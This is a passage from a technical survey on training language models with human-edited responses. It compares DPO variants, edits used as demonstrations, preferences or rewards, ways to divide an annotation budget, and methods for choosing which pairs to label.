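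However, the penalty depends on the total for the whole response, so small gains elsewhere can mask a large fall at one important word. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied pairs prone to this problem in *TAB-PO*. Their models extracted structured records from clinical messages and scientific texts, and the two responses in a pair often differed in a single label. Experts' notes on ambiguous cases supplied 40% of the pairs, and software generated the rest from the model's mistakes.

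TAB-PO adds an SFT term only for tokens in the preferred response to which the model gives a probability below 87%. On the main labels in clinical messages, it raised the average F1 score of six models by 4.5 points over SFT, while DPO lowered it by 0.6 and DPO-Positive by 0.3. Reducing the threshold from 87% to 25%, so that the term applied to far fewer tokens, lowered one model's scores on the clinical task by an average of 18 points.

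*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) supports this focus on individual tokens. Much of the displacement came from a few tokens whose probability dropped sharply. Under DPO, a penalty aimed at those tokens kept the probability of the preferred responses roughly constant.

*TD-DPO* (2026) instead gives more weight to the changed passages in the dispreferred response and less to the text it shares with the preferred one. On dialogues about autism support, where the aim was to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, it averaged 90.9 across nine settings, compared with 84.1 for DPO. The method doesn't change the weights in the preferred response, so the shared opening no longer cancels out and training pushes its probability up. Part of the gain may therefore come from something like SFT on the shared text.

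*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) instead removes the shared opening from the loss. This should make no difference with ordinary DPO, because the opening's terms cancel anyway. It matters only for losses that treat the two responses differently.

### When the model has overtaken its editors

These remedies assume that the edit is worth imitating, but it may no longer be once a developer replaces the model. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon. Translators had corrected the output of older translation systems, and the company wanted to use those corrections to train GPT-OSS 120B, whose own translations were already better overall than the corrections. The corrections were still better in a few respects, such as using the conversational Hindi that the company's style guide required.

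Translators had kept much of the old system's wording. Of about 24,000 Hindi corrections, 55% were closer to the old system's output than to the new model's, and 24% were closer to the new model's. Training the new model to imitate these corrections would teach it some of the old system's tendencies along with the improvements.

StalePO combines APO-down with a penalty that applies if the model becomes less likely to write its own original translation, which the developer can sample automatically before training. Another term limits how far the model's next-token probabilities move at each position. The table shows the change in the share of Hindi translations that passed all seven of a language model's quality checks.

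| Training method | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SFT on the corrections | +1.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| APO-down | +0.6 |
| APO-down with protection for the model's own translation | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +14.9 |

Professional translators checked 2,000 segments and found a similar gain of 13.8 points. Turkish improved by 4.6 points, but no human checked that result. Dhaipule and colleagues say that all three parts are necessary, but two of them achieved half the gain. Accuracy on the Hindi data fell by 5.4 points because the model sometimes simplified too much. Each result comes from a single training run. Amazon did not disclose the starting pass rates, so it is hard to judge how large the improvement is in practice.

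A team that tested the models against its own old corrections would have wrongly chosen SFT. SFT scored 45.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, while StalePO scored 36.4, slightly below the untrained model's 37.4.

### Which losses suit edited pairs?

When new corrections are clearly better than the model's usual answers, the best-supported loss is one that raises the preferred response's probability, such as APO-zero. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) used APO-zero to raise this probability because its pairs differed by a single phrase or token. DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term are also designed to raise it. If correctness depends on a few words, TAB-PO's results support protecting those words individually.

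If the model's own answers are now mostly better than the corrections, APO-down is a better starting point, combined with some protection for those answers. StalePO is a poor choice when the corrections are better in every respect, because it discourages the model from writing them. It also can't help when the model's answers are already better in every respect.

Plain DPO can fail on edited pairs, so it needs monitoring. CH-Wang and colleagues found that it could break down on stepwise edits. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), the probability of both the preferred and dispreferred responses fell, and the model's text degenerated until the team added a term that raised the probability of the preferred response. A developer can catch this early by tracking the log-probability of preferred responses on held-out pairs and reading some of the model's new answers.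 A fall in probability matters less if those answers are still good.

If edits were collected over several model versions, some will be worse than what the current model writes and others won't. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest scoring each pair with a reward model and using the score to choose between APO-zero and APO-down for that pair, but they haven't tested this.

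## Should a rewritten response serve as a demonstration, a preference or a reward signal?

A developer can turn a corrected draft into a preference pair, train the model to imitate the correction, or use the amount of editing as a penalty so that the model learns to write drafts that need less of it. The annotator's time costs the same in each case, so the return on that spending depends on how the developer uses the edit.

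*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares using edits as demonstrations, preferences and reward signals. It considers people who correct an assistant's emails or code for their own purposes, which gives the developer edits for free, but the mathematics is the same when the developer pays for them.

### Three objectives for one edit

Suppose that for prompt x the model wrote y and a person changed it to y′. With h again standing for the log-ratio from the DPO loss, the three objectives are

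$$\begin{aligned}\text{imitate:}\quad & \min_\pi\; -\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \pi(y_i' \mid x_i)\\ \text{prefer:}\quad & \min_\pi\; -\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_i') - h(y_i)]\big)\\ \text{penalize editing:}\quad & \min_\pi\; \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat c(x_i, y) + \beta\, h(y)\big]\end{aligned}$$

A developer can use rewritten responses as demonstrations by running SFT on them, or as preferences by running DPO with the rewrite as the preferred response. To use them as a reward signal, the developer counts the changes in each edit, fits a model ĉ that predicts how much editing any response will need, and uses reinforcement learning to lower that prediction. Misra and colleagues analysed a cautious version of this method, which assumes the most editing consistent with the data, but they did not run it because it was hard to implement.

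The number of changes is also a crude measure of quality. Correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg changes one word, while making an email friendlier might change thirty. Training a model on this penalty would put far more weight on tone than on the correct dose. The penalty would also score a response as perfect whenever a busy user left its mistakes in.

### How good do the edits have to be?

To compare the methods, Misra and colleagues assume that people's edits satisfy a balance equation:

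$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a person turns y into y′, and π* is the ideal model. If the ideal model would write answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, the assumption is that people turn B into A four times as often as A into B. Edits then follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with higher rewards for responses that need less editing. That justifies using DPO even though y and y′ are not independent samples.

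The equation suits a crowd of users with different tastes better than it suits a paid editor, who follows a style guide and so should never turn A into B.

They also assume that a person has at least probability γ of turning any draft straight into the best response, which determines how well imitation can work. Suppose γ is 0.4 and the model's drafts are 0.5 from the ideal, with half the probability on wrong responses. The edited responses are then at most 0.3 from the ideal. Collecting more edits helps the model imitate them more accurately, but if they are 0.3 away, more edits can't close that distance.

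DPO has no such floor, because it needs only the direction of each improvement. But its comparisons must cover the kinds of response the trained model might write, or the number of edits required grows quickly. The editing penalty needs the least data when the amount of editing is easy to predict and the starting model already writes good responses fairly often. These results are upper limits on the data each method needs, so they indicate when a method is safe but not which one will perform best on a given task.

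### Imitation and preference together

Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on summaries and emails, using language models to simulate users. Each simulated user had hidden preferences that depended on the type of article, such as bullet points for one type and a question-and-answer format for another. Thorough users fixed every problem in a draft, while partial users fixed only some each time. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then measured how much a thorough user changed in 200 new responses. The table shows the number of changes per word of the draft, so lower is better.

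| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

SFT's results matched the theory. On summaries, it helped a lot when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. DPO worked equally well with thorough and partial edits on emails, but on summaries with thorough edits it left the model worse than before training. DPO-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, even though the team tried many settings. The team cut off repeated text before scoring.

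Training on the sum of the two losses gave by far the best summaries. Developers also use the SFT term in this sum to stop preferred responses from losing probability. The combined loss failed on partially edited emails, where the model did no better than an untrained one. The team suspects that it chose a poor weight for the SFT term.

The last row is their other combined method. It keeps all the trained models, tries each one on real requests, and gradually favours the one whose responses need the least editing. Misra and colleagues emphasize that its largest shortfall from the best method in each setting was smaller than any other method's. But the difference from the added losses was negligible (0.159 against 0.161), and it did worse than the added losses in three of the four settings. It also needs live users, so it is of little use to a team that is still building a dataset.

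The pattern was similar when a different language model played the user at test time, but no people took part. A team paying for edits can use the same edit for both imitation and preference training, and the second use requires only more computing time.

### Why SFT came first in translation

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) had already tried this with human edits in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*. Translation companies routinely pay people to correct machine translations, then publish the correction and discard the draft. Berger and colleagues kept both, and argue that such pairs are more reliable than ordinary preference labels because the editor wrote one response specifically to improve on the other.

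They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, on 7,000 corrected translations from English into German and 9,290 into Russian. Instead of DPO they used Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), whose loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

IPO aims for a fixed difference between a correction and its draft, which is 5 at their setting of β = 0.1, whereas DPO would keep widening the difference. They also tried a version called dCPO, which includes an SFT term. The table gives scores out of 100 from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality.

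| | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine translations | 94.47 | 91.35 |
| Human corrections | 97.01 | 93.78 |
| Tower-Base before training | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| SFT | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| dCPO | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| SFT, then dCPO | 97.57 | 94.76 |

The Russian results show why the order matters. Before training, Tower-Base often translated its instructions, rather than the source text, into Russian. IPO could teach it to rank a correction above a draft, but the model would still rarely produce anything like either. SFT taught it to translate the text, and preference training could then refine its translations. For German, which the model could already translate, IPO alone did slightly better than SFT.

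SFT made the uncorrected drafts more likely as well as the corrections. The model never trained on the drafts, but they share many words with the corrections. In Russian, the drafts gained more probability than the corrections did. After SFT, the model gave the better translation the higher probability in 57% of edited test pairs, slightly less often than before training. SFT followed by dCPO raised this to 68%.

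Once the model could translate, preference training added only 0.56 points for German and 1.21 for Russian. The team used a smaller version of the same judge to decide when to stop training, and no people rated the results. MetricX, a separate automatic judge, also gave the highest scores to SFT followed by preference training.

A draft that needs no correction can still serve as a demonstration, but it produces no preference pair, so the share of unedited drafts also matters for the budget. Editors left 57% of the Russian translations unchanged, compared with 6% of the German ones.

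### Giving each word its own reward

A reward model normally gives one score to a whole response, so reinforcement learning must infer which words affected it. An edit provides some of that information. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used edits to train a reward model that scores every token.

They took the dispreferred response from each pair in an existing dataset and had it improved with as few changes as possible. The paper describes this as a job for annotators, but the language model Claude 2 made the edits in the experiments. A response's reward is the average of its tokens' rewards, and training makes the edited version score higher than the original. If the two versions have the same length and the unchanged tokens have the same reward in both, those tokens cancel out and the loss becomes

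$$\mathcal{L} \approx -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in \text{changed}} r_t(y') - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in \text{changed}} r_t(y)\Big)\Big]$$

where T is the number of tokens. Only the changed words then affect the loss, so the reward model learns to raise the score of the new words and lower that of the old ones. The cancellation is an assumption, though. The network reads each token in context, so it can score the word "capital" differently after "Canberra" than after "Sydney", and nothing in the loss prevents this.

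Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with each reward model using PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm. Claude compared each trained model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The model trained on ordinary preference pairs won 46.5% of comparisons. Replacing those pairs with edited ones raised this to 51.2%, and scoring each token raised it to 51.6%, with a margin of 1.8 points on each figure. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the edited data, and the benefit of token-level scores is too small to distinguish from noise. However, token-level scores did cut the time PPO needed from four hours to two.

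The reward model's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 85.2% after training on edited pairs. But Claude both made the edits and judged the final answers, so the reward model may have partly learned to recognize Claude's style, which Claude also preferred as a judge.

### Quality or traces of editing?

The same problem could arise with human editors. If people have edited every preferred response in a dataset and none of the dispreferred ones, a reward model can reach high accuracy by detecting human wording. Reinforcement learning would then teach the language model to imitate superficial signs of editing. ByteDance gave a similar reason for not deliberately adding errors to its reward data.

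The best evidence on this question comes from creative writing. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 paragraphs written by language models and edited by professional writers. The writers made about eight changes to each paragraph and scored it from 1 to 10 before and after. The researchers then tested the reward models and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on five sets of writing comparisons. Pangram doesn't measure quality, so its score shows how well a model could do just by preferring text that looks human.

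| Test set | What the pairs contain | Best reward model | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | AI and human writing | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | AI and human stories, some pairs both AI | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| LAMP | AI paragraphs and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | two human writers | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | two AI responses, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |

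The reward model's near-perfect score on Synthetic Mirror is no evidence of literary judgement, since the detector did just as well. Without that set, the reward model averages 68% and the detector 56%. The comparison between two human writers is more informative, because there the reward model was right two-thirds of the time while the detector performed at chance. The reward model had evidently learned something about quality. But it also performed at chance on LM Arena, where members of the public, not experts, judged pairs of AI responses.

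Chakrabarty and colleagues then had a language model produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring edit. Nine professional writers ranked that edit, the draft, and a random edit that had scored at least as high as the draft. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. A language model had written all three, so the reward model could not have succeeded just by detecting human writing. When two responses' scores differed by half a point or less, a writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the scores differed by more than three points.

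The researchers also believed that a reward model trained only on edits couldn't reward writing for being better than an edited AI paragraph. Before using the model to compare language models with published authors, they therefore added 180 paragraphs by professional and student writers to its training data. A team that expects its model to write much better than its editors' revisions would face the same limit.

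A developer can reduce the risk more directly by putting edited text on both sides of the pair. Wang and colleagues did this in HelpSteer3 by pairing good human edits with bad ones. A reward model can't distinguish those by detecting human editing, although it could still use length, since the bad edits were shorter on average. As a simple check, any team can run an AI detector on its test pairs. If the detector predicts the preferred response nearly as well as the reward model does, the team can't conclude from the test that the reward model has learned about quality.

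### How far do DPO findings apply to RLHF?

Most of the evidence on improving preferred responses and rewriting dispreferred ones comes from DPO. Only part of it should apply to RLHF, where the preference pairs train only the reward model and the language model learns from its own new answers.

Pan and colleagues' finding that better preferred responses help most may therefore not hold in RLHF. A reward model can learn from two mediocre answers what makes one better, and the language model never has to imitate either. However, the reward model will later have to score better answers, so it probably needs some in its training data too. Likelihood displacement doesn't occur while fitting a reward model, because it is specific to losses such as DPO that train on the probabilities of the two responses. Fitting a reward model to unfamiliar human wording also doesn't damage the language model's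 older abilities, although a reward model trained only on that wording may misjudge the language model's own answers.

Wrong labels and accidental differences between responses matter in both methods. They may do more harm in RLHF, because reinforcement learning searches for answers that score highly, including ones that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues' experiment, the closest to a direct test, suggests that a repaired response paired with its original can work better than an ordinary ranked pair in RLHF, as such pairs did in some DPO experiments. But it used a small, old model and no human editors, and it didn't compare improving the preferred response with making the dispreferred one worse. A team that uses RLHF should treat the DPO results on that question as a reasonable guess and test them on its own reward model.

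### Demonstrations or preference labels?

A team without edited responses has to decide how to split its budget between demonstrations and preference labels. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied this split with more than 1,000 training runs. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters on summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school maths, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. In each run they spent 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the budget on SFT and the rest on preference pairs, usually for DPO.

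With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. With larger budgets, the best results usually came from using more of the examples for preference data, often three-quarters of the total. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT.

Spending nothing on SFT was a mistake, especially in maths. The untrained model tended to answer a problem in a word or two, and 10,000 preference pairs failed to teach it to write out its reasoning in the required format because DPO penalizes large departures from the starting model. Using a tenth of the same budget for SFT fixed this and raised maths accuracy by 15 to 20%. Berger and colleagues saw much the same thing when Tower-Base couldn't yet translate into Russian. Both cases involve a base model, so a team starting from a model that already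 follows instructions has less need to buy demonstrations first.

One edit supplies both a demonstration and a preference, which favours edits if the same data can be used in both training stages. The evidence on this is mixed. Raghavendra and colleagues found in early experiments that using the same prompts in both stages reduced performance, and they kept the prompts separate from then on. Berger and colleagues got their best results using the same edits in both stages. The difference may come from the task or the loss, so a team planning to use its edits twice should try it on a small batch first.

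### What each label costs

Prices for human labels are hard to find because companies rarely disclose them. Raghavendra and colleagues collected two prices from earlier projects and added their own costs for GPT-4o labels. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid professional writers $100 for every ten rankings.

| Label | Price |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o demonstration | $0.0023 |
| GPT-4o preference | $0.0011 |
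| Human demonstration | $0.50–$1.00 |
| Human preference | $0.67 |
| Professional writer's ranking of three paragraphs | $10 |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a human demonstration costs one to two times as much as a preference, but their own figures give a range of 0.75 to 1.5. The two prices come from different projects with different tasks, so they are a weak basis for any ratio. They also look low for long responses, since correcting one of StepFun's image descriptions would cost about $4 at $20 an hour. At that price, reaching the 1,000-example threshold would cost about $4,000.

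The relative price of demonstrations and preferences may not matter much. In simulations on maths and instruction following, Raghavendra and colleagues varied the price of a demonstration from a fifth to ten times the price of a preference. SFT alone was the better use of money only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than preferences. Otherwise, it was better to buy some demonstrations and spend most of the rest on preferences.

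### How precise does the split have to be?

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, repeated the experiment with newer models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that many splits work almost equally well. On most tasks, the splits that reach at least 90% of the best score cover 55% to 75% of the possible range.

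This is consistent with the earlier finding that a good split can be worth four times as much data. Returns diminish as a dataset grows, so quadrupling it may raise the score by only a few percent. The tolerance for "nearly optimal" is also wide. If the best model solves 80% of maths problems, one that solves 72% still counts, and many of the edits and losses in this field can't add eight points.

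Larger models usually had a wider range of acceptable splits, and splits that worked on a small model usually worked on a larger one from the same family. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the smallest model in a family with five different splits, finding those that perform within 5% or 10% of the best, and using the midpoint for the large model. In their tests, the midpoint performed within 5% of the best split 94.3% of the time and within 10% 97.1% of the time. Because the acceptable ranges were so wide, an even split chosen without any experiment might also have succeeded often, but they don't report that comparison.

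The procedure tests every split at the full budget, including all demonstrations and all preferences, so a team planning to buy 10,000 labels would need 10,000 of each kind before it could decide which to buy. Synthetic or public data could replace the human labels in these tests, but the best split might then be different.

The study's main findings also held when the researchers replaced DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. This is some evidence that advice on splitting the budget applies beyond DPO. It doesn't show how many preference labels to buy for training a reward model, because the rewards came from automatic checks or existing reward models. Results below 5,000 examples were so erratic that the researchers left them out of their main analysis, which is a reason to treat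 the 1,000-example threshold as approximate.

### When is the cheaper label worth buying?

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, give a general rule for a similar choice. They consider a researcher who wants to estimate a statistic and has free but unreliable guesses from two AI models. For each item, the researcher can pay for the true answer or pay less to learn which guess is closer to it. The true answer also reveals which guess was closer, much as an edit also supplies a preference. When the researcher picks items at random, it is worth buying some preferences if

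$$\rho > \frac{e_1 - e_3}{e_2 - e_3}$$

Here ρ is the price of a true answer divided by the price of a preference, and e₁, e₂ and e₃ measure the information in a true answer, a preference and the free guesses alone. If a true answer adds ten units of information to the guesses and a preference adds two, preferences are worth buying once a true answer costs more than five times as much as a preference. The researcher still needs some true answers, because the uncertainty in the estimate grows without limit as their share approaches zero.

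Dong and colleagues tested the method by estimating how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe" in 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. For the same budget, the method gave narrower margins of error than buying only true answers. The preferences were unrealistically clean, though, because the team computed them from the human ratings instead of asking people to compare the guesses.

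The rule concerns statistical estimates, not language model training, and a demonstration is not a true answer in the rule's sense. It is still useful for weighing how informative an annotation is against how long it takes. At StepFun, correcting one draft took only 4% longer on average than ranking four, so a ranking would have to be about 96% as informative as an edit to be worth the time under this rule. For short summaries, where writing took more than three times as long as comparing, a comparison would need to be only about a third as informative.

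## How should a fixed budget be divided?

A team with a fixed number of annotator hours can spend them labelling more pairs, improving preferred responses or rewriting dispreferred ones. No published experiment appears to have split one budget between the last two. The closest studies split a budget between demonstrations and preference pairs. Any answer therefore has to combine separate measurements of how long editing takes and how better data affects training, and can only be a rough guide.

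### The equal-return rule

Suppose the team labels n pairs, improves w preferred responses and rewrites l dispreferred ones, and that each of these takes c_n, c_w and c_l hours respectively. If F(n, w, l) is the expected improvement in the trained model and B is the budget in hours, the problem is

$$\max_{n,\,w,\,l\,\ge\,0} F(n,w,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_n n + c_w w + c_l l \le B$$

Neither w nor l can exceed n, since each pair has only one response of each kind.

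Suppose the last hour spent improving preferred responses added 0.3 points to a benchmark score and the last hour of labelling added 0.1. Moving an hour from labelling to improving would gain 0.2 points at no extra cost. The team should keep moving hours until the last hour of each activity adds the same amount. An hour buys 1/c_w improved responses, so at the best split

$$\frac{1}{c_n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial n} = \frac{1}{c_w}\frac{\partial F}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{c_l}\frac{\partial F}{\partial l} = \lambda$$

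where λ is what one more hour of budget would add. The equalities apply only to activities that get some of the hours. An activity gets none if even its first hour would add less than λ. All the money goes to one activity when its last hour still adds more than the first hour of any other.

The best split depends on the size of the budget, as an invented example shows. Suppose h hours of improving preferred responses add 6 ln(1 + h/40) points, and h hours of rewriting dispreferred ones add 2 ln(1 + h/40). The first hour of rewriting adds about 0.05 points, and an hour of improving adds more than that until the team has spent 80 hours on it. A team with 80 hours or fewer should therefore spend them all on preferred responses. With 100 hours, it should spend 95 on preferred responses and 5 on dispreferred ones, and with 400 hours, 320 and 80.

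The rule can give a poor split if returns rise before they fall. If a model learns almost nothing from the first 200 edits of either kind, splitting a small budget could leave too few of each to help. The two activities also affect each other. Improving the preferred response widens the preference gap, so making the dispreferred response worse then adds less.

Sometimes none of the budget should go to labelling more pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial dataset barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs kept improving it.

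### Illustration: 100 hours of ranking or correcting

We can estimate how much annotation 100 hours would produce from the mean times Yang and colleagues recorded at StepFun for ranking four drafts, correcting one by hand, or correcting one with the token-level tool.

| Method | Prompts finished | Acceptable answers | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking four drafts | 526 | 275 | about 3,160 |
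| Post-editing | 506 | 506 | about 480 |
| Token-level correction | 698 | 698 | about 5,190 |

Token-level correction ranks first in every column, so it would get the whole budget if the team has a tool for it and a model that makes few mistakes.

Without the tool, post-editing gives about 230 more acceptable answers than ranking, and ranking gives about 2,680 more pairs. Post-editing is the better choice if one acceptable answer is worth more than about 12 pairs to the team. But three of the six pairs from each ranking follow from the other three, which compare each draft with the next one down. Counting only three pairs per ranking lowers the threshold to about five pairs per acceptable answer.

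These totals also count every answer as equally valuable. The model probably learns less from the 500th answer than from the fifth, so a mixture of ranking and correcting could beat either method alone if the model learns different things from each.

### Illustration: when would rewriting the dispreferred response pay better?

Suppose a dataset has N pairs, and one edit takes c hours and changes a response's quality by q points in the useful direction. The edit changes the dataset's average by q/N. If the model gains s benchmark points for each point of change in that average, the return on an hour is

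$$\text{return per hour} = \frac{s\,q}{N\,c}$$

Pan and colleagues' results give rough values of s for each side of the pair, although the researchers did not edit any responses. Raising the quality of both responses added about 4.0 AlpacaEval 2 points per point of reward-model score in the datasets with wide gaps, and about 2.3 in those with narrow gaps. Lowering only the dispreferred response added about 0.9 and 0.25, respectively.

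The break-even cost ratio in the table is the return on the preferred side divided by the return on the dispreferred side. Rewriting the dispreferred response is the better use of time if the time it takes to raise a preferred response by one point, divided by the time it takes to lower a dispreferred one by one point, is greater than this ratio.

| Comparison | Preferred side | Dispreferred side | Break-even cost ratio |
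|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-gap datasets, AlpacaEval 2 | 4.0 | 0.86 | 4.6 |
| Narrow-gap datasets, AlpacaEval 2 | 2.3 | 0.25 | 9.3 |
| UltraFeedback tiers, AlpacaEval 2 | 2.7 | 0.55 | 4.9 |
| UltraFeedback tiers, other four benchmarks | 0.72 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| Open Assistant 2 tiers, AlpacaEval 2 | 1.4 | 0.40 | 3.5 |
| Open Assistant 2 tiers, other four benchmarks | 0.60 | 0.09 | 6.4 |

If raising a preferred response by a point takes twice as long as lowering a dispreferred one by a point, improving preferred responses is the better use of the budget in five of the six comparisons. If it takes ten times as long, rewriting dispreferred responses is better in all six. At five times, the results are mixed and the two options are about equally good.

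In the top two rows, the dispreferred responses improved along with the preferred ones, so a team would have to pay for edits to both to reproduce the change. But in the two comparisons where only the preferred response changed, the return was 2.6 and 5.5 points per point of quality, no lower than when both improved.

The ratios are rough, partly because the returns on the dispreferred side are so small that small errors in them change the ratio a lot. The 0.25 comes from a gain of only 0.8 benchmark points. If the true gain were 2 points, the break-even ratio would fall from 9.3 to 3.7, and if it were zero, rewriting dispreferred responses would not be worthwhile at any price.

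The work needed to raise a response's reward-model score by one point also varies. Correcting a wrong date might add the first point in a minute, while adding the second might require restructuring the response. The benefit of each point varies too. In the UltraFeedback experiments, moving the preferred responses from low to medium quality gained 1.3 benchmark points per point of reward-model score, compared with 4.4 from medium to high and 2.4 from high to best. These gains don't show the steady decline that would justify splitting paid editing between preferred and dispreferred responses.

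Free alternatives to paid rewriting may matter more than any of these ratios. If a team already samples its dispreferred responses from a small model, paying annotators to rewrite them would probably add very little further improvement.

The formula also implies that a small editing budget can do little to improve a large dataset. UltraFeedback supplied 41,633 pairs. If each correction took StepFun's mean of 711 seconds and added one point of quality, correcting every preferred response would take about 8,200 hours, or $164,000 at $20 an hour, and would gain about 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. A hundred hours would cover just over 1% of those pairs. Correcting the 4,603 pairs from Open Assistant 2 at the same speed would take about 909 hours.

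A minority of pairs may matter more than the average suggests, as happened when Pan and colleagues added on-policy responses for a tenth of the prompts. Still, a team with 100 hours will probably get more from building a small dataset, or from training a model on its edits to make many more, as NVIDIA did.

### Should annotators rank before they edit?

It seems efficient to rank the drafts first and edit only when none is acceptable. If ranking takes c_r hours, editing takes c_e, and the best draft is acceptable with probability p, the average cost per prompt is c_r + (1 − p)c_e. Editing every prompt costs c_e. Ranking first is therefore cheaper only if

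$$c_r < p\,c_e$$

At StepFun, p was 52% and the mean editing time was 711 seconds, so ranking first would save time only if ranking took less than 372 seconds on average. The median ranking time was 336 seconds, but the mean was 684. At that mean, ranking first would finish only about 350 prompts in 100 hours, compared with 506 for editing everything. The real figure might be higher, because annotators would already have read the draft they edit, but the prompts without an acceptable draft are probably harder and slower to edit, which would lower it.

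The 52% may also be too high. Post-editors left only one of the 21 first drafts unchanged. If each draft had that chance independently, the best of four would be acceptable for about 18% of prompts, and ranking would save time only if it took less than about two minutes. The post-editors may have corrected answers that the rankers would have accepted, though with only 21 prompts the difference could also be due to chance. A team can settle this by having the same people apply the same written standard to both tasks.

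The rule works better when a reward model chooses the draft and a person only checks it. If the reward model chose as well as StepFun's annotators and each check took two minutes, each prompt would take about 459 seconds on average. The team would finish about 785 prompts in 100 hours, more than with any method in the first illustration. Two minutes is a guess, and a reward model will sometimes choose a worse draft than a person would.

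### Choosing which pairs to label

Researchers have tested many ways to choose which responses people should compare, though usually with labels from a reward model. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) recommends choosing the best of a larger number of responses when human labels are scarce, and collecting more comparisons from fewer responses when labels are cheap. However, it underestimates how many comparisons it takes to find the best of N responses. Its figure, log₂ N, is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of eight responses takes three rounds but seven comparisons.

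A large pool is more attractive if software can narrow it down before a person sees it. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, sampled 128 responses to each prompt and sent only two for labelling. For two responses, their method maximizes

$$Q(y_1) + Q(y_2) - \lambda\,u(y_1,y_2)$$

Here u is the similarity in meaning between two responses, Q is a response's average similarity to the other samples, and λ now sets how much diversity matters. The method treats typical responses as good and avoids choosing two that resemble each other.

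They trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and measured how often a reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the starting model's. Every row of the table except the last uses the same number of labels.

| Responses labelled | Share of prompts used | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | all | 57.1–57.9% |
| Two typical responses, ignoring diversity | all | 55.3% |
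| Two typical and different responses | all | 60.3% |
| All of 4 | 1/2 | 58.2% |
| All of 128 | 1/64 | 52.9% |
| All of 128, with 64 times as many labels | all | 67.3% |

Diversity matters, since choosing typical responses without it did worse than choosing at random. Covering many prompts matters too, but on a dataset of requests for help, labelling eight responses to each of a quarter of the prompts also worked well, so the best balance depends on the task. The method's advantage was smaller under a second reward model, with a win rate of 57.0% compared with 55.5% to 56.2% for random choice.

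The other common approach is to label the pairs the model is unsure about. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses to each prompt and used the model's own DPO rewards to predict the margin within each of the 28 possible pairs. Training on the pairs with the smallest predicted margins beat random selection, which beat training on the pairs with the largest. Adding the 5,000 largest-margin pairs to a set of 15,000 lowered the win rate.

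The model can predict a small margin between two responses even when one is better. It ranked the selected pairs correctly only about 55% of the time, so it may have missed a real difference in many of them. But some of these pairs will be true near ties, which people label slowly and inconsistently. The researchers acknowledge that they counted every label as equally expensive.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, used a more elaborate measure of uncertainty. Their method chooses the pair with the largest value of

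$$\big\lVert \nabla r(x,y_1) - \nabla r(x,y_2) \big\rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

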